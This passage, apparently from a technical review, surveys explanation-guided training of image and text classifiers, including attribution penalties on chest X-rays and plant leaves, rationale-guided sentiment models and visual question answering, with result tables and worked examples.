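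*Influence Tuning* (2021) also uses influence to make a model unlearn misleading patterns, and in a controlled test it outperformed baselines that use adversarial training.

### Later tests with an average background

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo and colleagues left the influence penalty out of their comparison because its code was not public and the penalty was hard to re-implement. They tested the gradient penalty on a small network trained from scratch, and replaced the background of the test images with the average colour of the training images. Ghitu and colleagues later tested the same penalty on the leaves with a nearly identical network.

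The groups here are the two labels, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two class accuracies. The last column can be calculated from the other two. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Study and method | Average accuracy (%) | Worse class (%) | Better class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues, no penalty | 71.3 ± 2.5 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 87.8 |
| Heo and colleagues, gradient penalty | 72.4 ± 1.3 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 76.6 |
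| Ghitu and colleagues, no penalty | 70.8 ± 1.9 | 52.5 ± 10.0 | 89.1 |
| Ghitu and colleagues, gradient penalty | 74.5 ± 6.2 | 64.8 ± 20.6 | 84.3 |

In the 2023 results, the worse class gained 13.4 points, but the better class lost 11.2. The penalized network was less biased towards one answer when the agar was missing, but hardly better at telling healthy from infected leaves.

A test with background noise gives stronger evidence of a benefit. With mild noise, the penalty raised average accuracy from 59.8 to 71.6 percent. With noise 30 times as strong, both networks were about 56 percent accurate. This fits the worry that penalizing slopes at the training images protects against small changes but not large ones.

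The spread of 20.6 points in the 2025 results matters to anyone who plans to train a single network. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, about one penalized network in four would misclassify more than half of the leaves in one class. A penalized network would also do worse than a new unpenalized one about three times in ten. If the figures come from three runs, as in the earlier study, the uncertainty in the penalty's average is about 12 points, as large as the gain.

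The earlier study's spread of only 1.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true spread were 20.6 points, three runs would agree that closely less than once in a hundred times, so some detail of the training probably matters. The data alone doesn't explain the larger spread either, since Ghitu and colleagues reached 82.3 ± 1.1 percent with a version that penalizes guaranteed bounds on the gradient.

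A user should therefore train several networks, test each one on images with altered backgrounds, and choose between them using a separate set of such images. Adjusting the threshold between the two classes may also help. Average accuracy varied much less than accuracy on the worse class, so when accuracy was low on one class, it tended to be high on the other.

### How much marking is enough?

The biologist had to make only one decision for the leaf masks because the background is irrelevant in every image. For other tasks, a person has to mark each image, and drawing a box is quicker than tracing an outline. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) cite Rao and colleagues (2023) as evidence that boxes are good enough to guide a model's attributions, and apply this kind of guidance to chest X-rays in *Attri-Net*.

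Whether a box is safe probably depends on whether it surrounds the shortcut or the relevant object. Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged their own method's masks. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because they then also covered relevant features, while shrinking them made little difference. The researchers concluded that the quality of masks matters more than their number. A box around a shortcut may include relevant pixels, like an enlarged mask, whereas a box around the relevant object leaves some irrelevant pixels unpenalized, like a shrunken one. For a round leaf disc, about 21 percent of a tight square box would be agar. Leaving that agar unpenalized could be enough to preserve the shortcut, but nobody has tested this on the leaves.

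The decoy digits already showed that not every image needs a mask. Ghitu and colleagues report that their method works with masks on 20 percent of the training examples. On a harder dataset, skin images with large coloured patches, most methods got slightly worse as the share of masks fell.

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) ask people to highlight the part of an image that supports its label, rather than the part the model should ignore. Their method alternates between training the network on the labels and training an added layer to make the internal features of the whole image resemble those of the highlighted part alone. It doesn't use an attribution method.

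They trained networks on 50 simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, and cats, which have round ones. They tested the networks on the heads alone. Accuracy was 77 percent with their method, 62 percent with a gradient penalty and 59 percent with labels only. In another experiment, only 10 of 100 drawings showed foxes. Highlighting those 10 gave 64 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for highlighting all 100 and 57 percent for highlighting none. With 1,000 drawings in the same proportions, highlighting no longer helped.

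Tao and Shokri price crowd work at 1.2 cents per label and 3.6 cents per box, so labelling 1,000 images costs $12. They report that highlighting reduces the number of images needed by a factor of at least 3, and sometimes 10. Adding both labels and boxes to a third as many images would cost $16, and to a tenth as many, $4.80. Boxes save money on annotation only if they reduce the number of images more than fourfold, though smaller reductions can be worthwhile when each image requires growing and infecting a plant.

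Highlighting the right reason on the leaves would be difficult because about half of the infected samples had no visible spots. But the biologist could rule out the agar without knowing what distinguishes those samples from healthy leaves.

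## Chest X-rays: relevance propagation and the value of masks

An attribution prior for chest X-rays can require that a diagnosis of lung disease come from the lungs. Software can outline the lungs automatically, so the masks don't have to be drawn by hand. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, used such masks in an attribution penalty, and their networks became much more accurate on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, also found that masks can help when the hospital changes between training and testing. But the networks that improved were often not the ones whose attributions moved into the masked region.

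### Handing back the score

Bassi and colleagues penalize attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts from the network's score for one class and hands that score back layer by layer until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. If unit k adds up its inputs as zₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖaⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of unit j in the layer below, then unit j receives

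Rⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖaⱼ / zₖ) · Rₖ.

Suppose the lung and the hospital tag both have the value 1 and feed a layer of two units:

h₁ = ReLU(3 · lung + tag) = 4,
h₂ = ReLU(3 · tag − lung) = 2.

The pneumonia score is h₁ + h₂ = 6, so the units start with relevances of 4 and 2. The lung supplied three quarters of the first unit's input, so it gets 3 of that unit's relevance and the tag gets 1. In the second unit, the lung contributed −1 and the tag 3, for a total of 2, so their relevances are −1 and 3. Altogether, the lung has a relevance of 2 and the tag 4, which add up to the score.

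In a ReLU network, this basic rule gives the same result as multiplying the input gradient by the input. Here the gradients are 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. Such attributions are noisy in deep networks, so Bassi and colleagues add a small constant, 0.01, to the size of each zₖ. This reduces the relevance passed back through units in which large contributions nearly cancel. For example, suppose a unit receives 5 and −4.99, for a total of 0.01, and feeds the score with a weight of 1. The basic rule passes back relevances of 5 and −4.99, and the constant halves both. A unit with a total of 2 still passes back 99.5 percent of its relevance.

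A feature's relevance can still differ from how much the model relies on it. In the example, blacking out the tag would lower the score by 3, from 6 to 3, although the tag's relevance is 4.

### The background penalty

The training loss is

(1 − P) · classification loss + P · (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂),

where P sets the strength of the explanation loss. L₁ penalizes relevance outside the lungs. L₂ keeps the total relevance inside the lungs within a fixed range, which stops the maps from vanishing or exploding during training. Bassi and colleagues compute L₁ for each relevance map as follows:

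1. Take the absolute value of every pixel's relevance and divide it by the average inside the lungs.
2. Set the lungs to zero and pool the remaining pixels into one number r, giving the largest values the most weight.
3. Add ln(1 + r) to the loss (with their usual settings).

In the example, r is 4/2 = 2 and the penalty is ln 3, or 1.10. Halving both relevances would leave the penalty unchanged, so the network has to reduce the tag's relevance relative to the lung's. The extra weight on large values matters because a small tag would hardly affect an average over thousands of background pixels.

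Each image needs a relevance map for every class. Otherwise a network could use the tag as evidence against "normal" instead of evidence for "pneumonia", and a penalty on the pneumonia map alone would miss it. Computing a map for every class slows training when there are many classes.

Bassi and colleagues wrote relevance propagation as a series of differentiable operations so that the penalty could be used in training. The software can backpropagate from the maps to the weights, as it does with gradient penalties. The trained network needs neither masks nor maps and runs as fast as an ordinary one.

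### Triangles, circles and squares

Bassi and colleagues first tested the penalty with artificial shortcuts. They added a triangle, circle or square to the background of the training images, using one shape per class. They tested the networks on images with the same marks, with no marks, and with the mark of a wrong class. The table shows the F1 score averaged over classes for 501 photographs of three dog breeds and for a COVID-19 dataset of 13,932 X-rays.

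| Training method | Dogs, same marks | Dogs, no marks | Dogs, misleading marks | COVID-19, same marks | COVID-19, no marks | COVID-19, misleading marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| GradCAM penalty | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Gradient × input penalty | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.417 |
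| Background removed first | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| Relevance penalty | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

Changing the marks directly tests whether a network relies on them. For the network trained with the relevance penalty, the change had almost no effect on F1, and the same was true in a third experiment with 30,000 photographs of faces. The GradCAM penalty did much worse. Bassi and colleagues explain that a network can learn to produce GradCAM maps that highlight nothing in the background while the background still influences its answers.

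The input-gradient penalty had already worked on Decoy MNIST, but on a network with two small hidden layers. Gradient × input matched relevance propagation on the dogs, where the network had 19 layers, but not on the X-rays, where it had 121. This fits the claim that noise in deep networks makes gradient penalties fail.

### X-rays from outside hospitals

Large public collections of COVID-19 or tuberculosis X-rays often contain few or no healthy patients, so researchers add healthy X-rays from other sources. Anything that reveals an image's source then predicts the diagnosis. Bassi and colleagues trained on such mixed collections and tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

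| Training method | COVID-19, F1 | COVID-19, AUC | Tuberculosis, F1 | Tuberculosis, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| GradCAM penalty | 0.466 | 0.724 | 0.599 | 0.676 |
| Lungs segmented first | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| Relevance penalty | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.809 |

On tuberculosis images from the training sources, where the shortcut worked, the ordinary network scored slightly higher than the penalized one, with an F1 above 0.985 compared with 0.974. It was much worse than the penalized network on images where the shortcut didn't work.

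The tuberculosis result is more convincing than the COVID-19 result because both classes in its external test came from the same database. The COVID-19 images came from different collections than the healthy and pneumonia images in both training and testing, so cues to an image's source might still have helped the networks classify it. The reported intervals reflect only the number of test images, not how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained.

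An alternative is to segment the lungs first. One network outlines the lungs, and a second classifies the image with everything else erased. Artificial marks didn't affect this method either, but it did worse than the penalized network at the outside hospitals. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the second network may learn from the shape of the outline. This method also has to run both networks to classify an image, while the penalized network is 70 to 108 percent faster and has almost 80 percent fewer parameters. The segmentation step is still needed after training. When Bassi and colleagues gave the second network whole X-rays, its F1 score on COVID-19 fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

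Training on relevance maps also works for vision transformers, at least on photographs. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) fine-tuned pretrained transformers on only three images from each of 500 ImageNet categories. Their loss pushes relevance towards 0 in the background and, more weakly, towards 1 on the object, while a third term keeps the network close to its original predictions. Averaged over seven networks, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and by 5.0 on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. The gain was only 0.9 points on sketches, which often have no background to ignore. Automatically generated masks worked about as well as human ones.

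### The red-herring study

Viviano and colleagues tested whether models with better attributions also generalize better. They combined chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest from Spain and ChestX-ray8 from the NIH, so that a model could use the source hospital as a shortcut for diagnosing an enlarged heart. In training, 90 percent of the sick patients came from PadChest and 10 percent from NIH. They reversed these shares in the validation and test sets. The two collections differed visibly around the shoulders, so they used a circular mask to mark the edges of the image as irrelevant.

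In a second dataset, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam. In training, 90 percent of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed from one direction, front or back, and the test set again reversed this pattern. Here the masks were boxes that radiologists had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

They compared five ways of using the masks:

- **Masked training** shuffles the pixels outside the mask in the training images.
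- **Activation matching** penalizes differences between the network's internal activations for the original image and for the shuffled one.
- **Adversarial training** has the same aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two sets of activations apart.
- **GradMask** penalizes the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two class scores.
- **The input-gradient penalty** is the one by Ross and colleagues.

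To score the attributions, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the relevant region contains and divided the number of pixels the two sets share by the number in their union. A perfect match scores 1. The overlap scores below are for integrated gradients, and all figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Training method | Hospital shortcut, AUC | Hospital shortcut, overlap | Beam shortcut, AUC | Beam shortcut, overlap |
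|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, data without the shortcut | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The method with the best AUC on the beam shortcut had the lowest overlap. On the hospital shortcut, masked training generalized best, although activation matching moved the attributions much further. Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between AUC and overlap across training runs on real X-rays, and they doubt that saliency maps can show whether a network has overfitted. Overlaps measured with input gradients and with occlusion also weren't reliably related to AUC, so the result doesn't depend on one attribution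 method.

However, the overlap score is a crude measure of where a network gets its evidence. If a box covers 5,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels and the network uses only 500 of them, the other 4,500 top-ranked pixels are arbitrary, and the overlap is about 0.1 even though the network uses nothing outside the box. None of the methods scored above 0.08 on the beam shortcut, so that experiment shows that generalization can improve without attributions moving into the box, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they do.

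The input-gradient penalty may also have done poorly because it was too weak. Viviano and colleagues searched strengths between 0.0001 and 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. The networks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the penalty was probably too weak on the beam shortcut, where it changed neither AUC nor overlap. GradMask penalizes the size of the gradient rather than its square, so small gradients count for more at the same strength.

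### Shortcuts without a location

A mask can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut lies outside the region the mask keeps. A scanner's contrast, noise or texture may affect the lungs as well as the background, so a network that uses only the lungs could still identify the hospital.

Several results fit this explanation. The triangles and squares were entirely in the background, and the relevance penalty removed their influence. In Viviano and colleagues' synthetic task, the network had to count crosses, and the shortcut was a box in a corner. Overlap and AUC did rise together on that task. But on the hospital shortcut, GradMask and activation matching moved attributions away from the edges and recovered less than a fifth of the lost AUC. The circular mask left most of the chest available, and Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an X-ray can reveal the hospital.

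The tuberculosis experiment supports the same conclusion. The relevance-trained network's F1 still fell from 0.974 to 0.738 at the outside hospitals. If the network ignored the real background as thoroughly as it ignored the artificial marks, the remaining drop must come from the lung region of the images, either from a scanner signature or from real differences between the patients.

The location of the shortcut can't fully explain these results, though. The beam's direction changes the appearance of the whole chest, yet activation matching recovered most of the lost AUC with the same boxes that didn't help the input-gradient penalty. On COVID-19, the relevance penalty reached an F1 of 0.773 and the input-gradient penalty reached 0.550, although both used masks of the same region. So a penalty can fail even when the mask is good enough. Activation matching also lowered the AUC from 0.76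 to 0.60 on beam data without the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues tuned every method on validation images with the reversed shortcut, which a hospital would not normally have.

More recent work confirms that X-rays carry strong signatures of their source, but doesn't show where in the image they are. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network identified almost perfectly which of four public datasets an X-ray came from. A useful next step would be to repeat this with the lungs alone, since a lung mask can't remove a signature that lies within them.

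At least some of the misleading information is outside the lungs. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller et al., 2025) trained networks on PadChest images with a rectangle covering the lungs blacked out. The networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease. Networks trained on whole images did better when tested on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs.

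A fair test of whether masks help at a new hospital would mask that hospital's images too. In the same study, however, Sourget and colleagues tested all their networks on whole images, which the networks trained only on lungs had never encountered. This mismatch may explain why the lung-only networks detected excess fluid around the lungs in NIH images with an AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.72 for networks trained on whole images. The same mismatch ruined the segmentation method of Bassi and colleagues when they removed its first step. It also affected the red-herring study, where masked training had an AUC of 0.50 on beam data without the shortcut.

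Building the attribution into the network doesn't guarantee that it ignores shortcuts either. In the classifier by Sun and colleagues, one network generates the changes that would make an X-ray look free of a disease, and a simple linear classifier uses only those changes to predict whether the disease is present. Training the first network to match its changes to annotated regions reduced reliance on artificial shortcuts. But that network still takes the whole X-ray as input, so in principle a tag could cause it to generate changes on the lung.

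### Plausible maps at new hospitals

Papers on newer training methods mostly report better maps, with less evidence about how the models perform at other hospitals. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) guides each diagnosis towards its own annotated region. The score for how well GradCAM maps match those regions rose by 0.34 to 0.50 across four networks, while predictive performance stayed about the same. The paper leaves tests of generalization to future work. *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines human guidance with a self-supervised constraint. It reports better generalization than two earlier guidance methods, as well as better-aligned attention.

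Masks can look useless when a model is tested on images from the same source as its training data. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), the network with the best average AUC (0.794) was trained on unmasked images. Masking removes shortcuts that still work on such test images, along with any useful evidence outside the lungs, so we can't infer from this result how masking would affect accuracy on images from other sources.

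Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined 303,768 decisions by each of two networks, using images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each attribution map concentrated on the chest, where an evenly spread map would score 1. For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false alarms. Concentration separated correct from false alarms no better than chance at NIH and Stanford (AUCs of 0.48 and 0.49), and only moderately well in Hanoi (0.62). The network's own confidence separated them better at all three sites, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.69.

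These networks were trained without an attribution penalty, so the study doesn't test whether training with masks works. It does support Viviano and colleagues' narrower claim that features inside the correct region can still be the wrong ones to rely on. The chest region in this study was also broad enough to include any scanner signature over the lungs.

Some failures at a new hospital come from the decision threshold rather than from which parts of the image a network relies on. At Stanford, the convolutional network still distinguished patients with fluid in the lungs from other patients well, with an AUC of 0.83. But with the threshold chosen at NIH, it detected only 0.8 percent of patients with fluid, compared with 42.4 percent at NIH. Chapagai and colleagues recommend adjusting the thresholds on a sample of local patients before using such a network. This adjustment requires labels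 but no masks.

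## Film reviews and visual questions: where the gains come from

On chest X-rays, the networks that generalized best were often not the ones whose attributions matched the masks best. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for a similar mismatch in text classifiers. They trained networks to judge whether a review is positive or negative, guiding them with rationales, the words that people consider the reasons for a label. They then used attribution methods not used in training to check whether the networks relied more on those words.

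### Guided and unguided attributions

The training data were 6,920 film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which people rated individual phrases as well as whole sentences. The rationales come from the phrase ratings. The explanation loss is the average absolute difference between each word's attribution and its target. When the attribution is attention, the target is 1/k for each of the k rationale words and 0 for every other word.

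Ferreira and colleagues guided each network with one of three attributions. The first, top-layer attention, is the weight that the network's summary of the text gives to each word's position in the last layer. The second, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of all the layers. The third is the gradient multiplied by the input.

For the checks, the researchers added two slower methods, ALTI and DecompX, which trace how each word's vector contributes to the result through all the layers. DecompX can include or leave out the final classification layer. These methods were also the best at finding influential words in the ordinary network. The researchers tested this by removing either the top-ranked words or all the others and recording how the prediction changed.

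They scored each method by how well it separates rationale words from the rest. The score is an AUC in percent, so a method that ranks words at random scores 50.

### Joint training

Ferreira and colleagues began with joint training, which minimizes the usual weighted sum of the two losses. The table shows agreement with the rationales on SST sentences held back from training, averaged over 15 runs. The last column gives the average F1 score on four review datasets outside SST: long film reviews (Movies), IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.

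| Guided attribution | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier | F1, unseen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 91.0 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 90.9 |
| Gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 90.4 |

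Guiding attention raised the agreement between the attention weights and the human rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, but the agreement for DecompX attributions that include the classifier barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that the network had learned to read reviews as people do.

ALTI, an exception among the unguided methods, rose by 5.5 points, more than the variation between runs can explain. However, ALTI uses the top layer's attention, so its rise may partly reflect the same change. In networks trained on the attention loss alone, which never learned to classify reviews, ALTI reached 78.2 while DecompX with the classifier fell to 52.0.

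F1 scores on unseen reviews rose slightly. With attention guidance, only the gain on Yelp, from 94.4 to 95.1, was more than twice its standard error. The largest gain was on Movies, from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because there were fewer bad runs. Guiding rollout improved the average F1 almost as much, although rollout's agreement with the rationales hardly changed. So the networks generalized a little better without any sign that they relied more on the rationale words.

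### How attention can change while the evidence stays the same

Top-layer attention describes only the last step of the computation. By then, earlier layers have mixed information from other words into the vector at each position.

Suppose a review contains the words "superb" and "Spielberg", and a two-layer network has learned to treat the director's name as a sign of a good review. In the first layer, the position of "superb" attends only to "Spielberg". In the second layer, the summary attends only to the position of "superb". Top-layer attention is then 1 for "superb" and 0 for "Spielberg", as the rationale requires. But the vector at the position of "superb" carries information about "Spielberg", so the network can still base its answer on the name.

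Rollout would detect this. Each layer adds what it gathers to the vector already at that position, so rollout gives half the weight to the old vector and half to the attention. The summary therefore draws half its content from the position of "superb", which draws equally from the words "superb" and "Spielberg", so each word gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To lower the share of "Spielberg", the network has to change its first layer too.

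Ferreira and colleagues call top-layer attention a local attribution and call the other methods global because they cover the whole network. They suggest that a network can satisfy a local loss without changing the evidence behind its answers, which they compare to "hacking" a reward. Their layer-by-layer measurements support this, since joint training with attention changed the agreement only at the top layer. A loss on a global attribution is harder to satisfy this way, but the attribution can still be wrong about what the network relies on. In the example, rollout would give both words 0.25 even if the later weights used only the vector's information about "Spielberg".

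### Constrained training

Joint training may have failed to change the global attributions because the explanation loss stayed high. With rollout, the loss ended at 0.064, while networks trained on it alone reached 0.032. Ferreira and colleagues chose λ by classification performance, which favours a high explanation loss if lowering it hurts accuracy.

They therefore trained a second set of networks to

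minimize L_cls subject to L_expl ≤ b,

where L_cls is the classification loss, L_expl the explanation loss, and b a bound close to the lowest explanation loss that training on it alone could reach. In practice, the weight on the explanation loss changes during training, rising while the loss is above the bound.

| Guided attribution, constrained | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier | F1, unseen reviews |
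|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 89.8 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| Gradient × input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 | 82.0 |

Constraining attention still had almost no effect on DecompX. Constraining rollout raised the agreement of every other method, and DecompX without the classifier rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But the average F1 on unseen reviews fell from 90.1 to 88.1. Constraining gradient × input lowered F1 further, and training was so unstable that only about one run in three met both goals.

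Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on rationale words does not seem to cause the improvement on unseen reviews. The joint results support this well. The constrained results are weaker evidence that relying on the right words does harm, because the networks had become worse at the task in general. With rollout, F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST's own test set, more than the average drop of 2.0 points on unseen reviews.

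The form of the constraint may explain part of that loss. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports that SST rationales contain 46 percent of the words on average. The constraint pushes the network to give all the rationale words nearly equal attributions, although a word like "superb" is much more informative about a review than most of the words around it. A looser bound, or a loss function that only required rationale words to rank above the others, might reduce accuracy less.

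The study covers one task and one pretrained model, BigBird. It also had no known shortcut to remove. The ordinary networks already scored as high on Yelp as on SST (94.4 on both), which left little room for a penalty to help. Greater reliance on the right features could help more on images like the decoy digits, where a shortcut greatly lowers the network's accuracy.

All the checks are themselves attributions. In networks trained on the rollout loss alone, DecompX attributions scored 83.3 for agreement with the rationales, even though these networks had not been trained to classify sentiment. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a network uses the rationale words to judge sentiment. A more direct check would replace the words outside the rationale and measure whether the penalized network's predictions change less than the ordinary network's.

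Agreement with rationales also didn't help to choose between trained networks. Across runs, neither agreement nor F1 score on SST predicted which networks would do best on unseen reviews, and neither did agreement measured on the unseen reviews themselves.

### Visual questions with wrong cues

If a penalty improves a network by directing it to the right evidence, the improvement should disappear when the annotations are wrong. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this on visual question answering (VQA), in which a network answers questions about photographs.

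The experiments used VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose most common answers differ between the training and test sets. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. A network can therefore learn a shortcut that ignores the photograph and gives the usual answer to each type of question.

Two methods had improved accuracy on this dataset using human annotations of the relevant image regions. HINT, which also appeared in the decoy-clothing experiments, trains the network so that the gradients of the correct answer rank the regions in the same order as people do. Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) penalizes the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct one to the most influential region.

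Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human scores with inverted ones, so that a region with importance s got 1 − s. They also tried random scores, either fixed or redrawn in every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
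| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Training the networks to rely on the wrong part of the photograph worked as well as training them to rely on the right part. Results differed by at most 0.2 points between the cues, while the gains over the ordinary network were 8 to 9 points.

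The gain came almost entirely from yes/no questions. HINT raised accuracy on these from 41.1 to 65.2 percent with human cues and to 67.2 percent with inverted cues. On questions answered with a number, many of which require finding and counting objects, human cues raised accuracy only from 12.0 to 13.8 percent. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods make the network rely less on which answers were common in training. This helps when the common answers change between training and testing, but on VQAv2, where they stay the same, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent.

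To test this explanation, they replaced HINT and SCR with a loss that uses no cues and pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero. Applying this loss to just 1 percent of the training examples gave a test accuracy of 48.9 percent. The cues are therefore unnecessary for the gain, but the mechanism remains unclear. If a flexible network minimized this loss exactly on all the training data, every answer's score would shrink by the same factor, so the top answer would stay the same. The forgetting probably depends on how training proceeds and when it stops.

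The human cues had some effect on the attributions. The rank correlation between the network's sensitivity and the human scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with HINT. But for 70 percent of the questions this network answered correctly, the region with the most influence on the answer was still not among the three most relevant.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, dispute how much such tests reveal about the methods. VQA networks often receive a list of features for each image region instead of the pixels, and these features can omit or misdescribe the object the question is about. A human cue may then point to a region whose features don't contain the answer. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective when the input contains the relevant information. With such input, correct cues might therefore work better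 than wrong ones, but this doesn't change where the earlier gains on VQA-CPv2 came from.

### What a wrong-annotation control measures

Adding an explanation loss redirects a network's attention, but it may also shrink the gradients, lengthen training or weaken the fit to the labels, and any of these can improve test accuracy. Training with wrong annotations keeps these side effects but removes the information that correct annotations provide. Subtracting the accuracy with wrong annotations from the accuracy with correct ones therefore estimates how much that information contributed.

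For HINT, this difference is 0.2 of the 8.1 points gained. When Friedrich and colleagues ran the same kind of control on Decoy MNIST, arbitrary masks produced only about a sixth of the gain from correct ones. The control therefore undermines the explanation for HINT's gain but supports the explanation for the gain on Decoy MNIST.

The type of wrong annotation matters because random cues sometimes mark the right region by accident, while inverted cues consistently favour the wrong ones. Wrong cues can also lower the score, which would make correct cues look more helpful than they are. On VQA questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0 percent with human cues and 45.1 with random ones, a difference of 2.9 points. But the ordinary network scored 47.2, so human cues added only 0.8 points over using none.

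Shuffling real annotations between examples preserves their length and style, so it can test whether their content matters. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) applies this test to language models trained to write an explanation along with each answer. Their task was natural language inference, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on shuffled explanations were less robust than those trained on the originals on every test set except HANS, which suggests that the content mattered. However, this method trains on written explanations and does not penalize attributions. For images, *VisFIS* (2022) includes a related control that compares training on image regions that people marked with training on random regions.

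### Larger gains without the control

Other studies of rationale-guided text classifiers report larger gains than Ferreira and colleagues found. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared three attribution methods and six measures of the distance between attributions and rationales. The table shows two of the strongest combinations, averaged over three runs. The sentiment networks used top-layer attention with the absolute difference, and the inference networks used gradient × input with a loss that only requires rationale words to rank above the others.

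| Test | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: SST (used for training), accuracy | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Sentiment: Amazon, accuracy | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| Sentiment: Yelp, accuracy | 92.1 | 94.8 |
| Sentiment: Movies, accuracy | 89.8 | 96.2 |
| Sentiment: edited IMDb reviews, consistency | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Inference: e-SNLI (used for training), F1 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Inference: MNLI, F1 | 46.2 | 55.3 |
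| Inference: edited sentence pairs, consistency | 16.8 | 16.2 |

The consistency scores come closest to measuring reliance on intended features. People or software made small edits that changed the meaning of a text, and a network is consistent on an example only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. Consistency rose by 7.4 points for sentiment but did not rise for inference, even though F1 on MNLI rose by 9.1 points.

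Some of the gains may also be smaller than they look. On Movies, accuracy without a penalty had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs, so the gain of 6.3 points is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Ferreira and colleagues used the same pretrained model and a very similar attention penalty with 15 runs, and gained 2.1 points on Movies.

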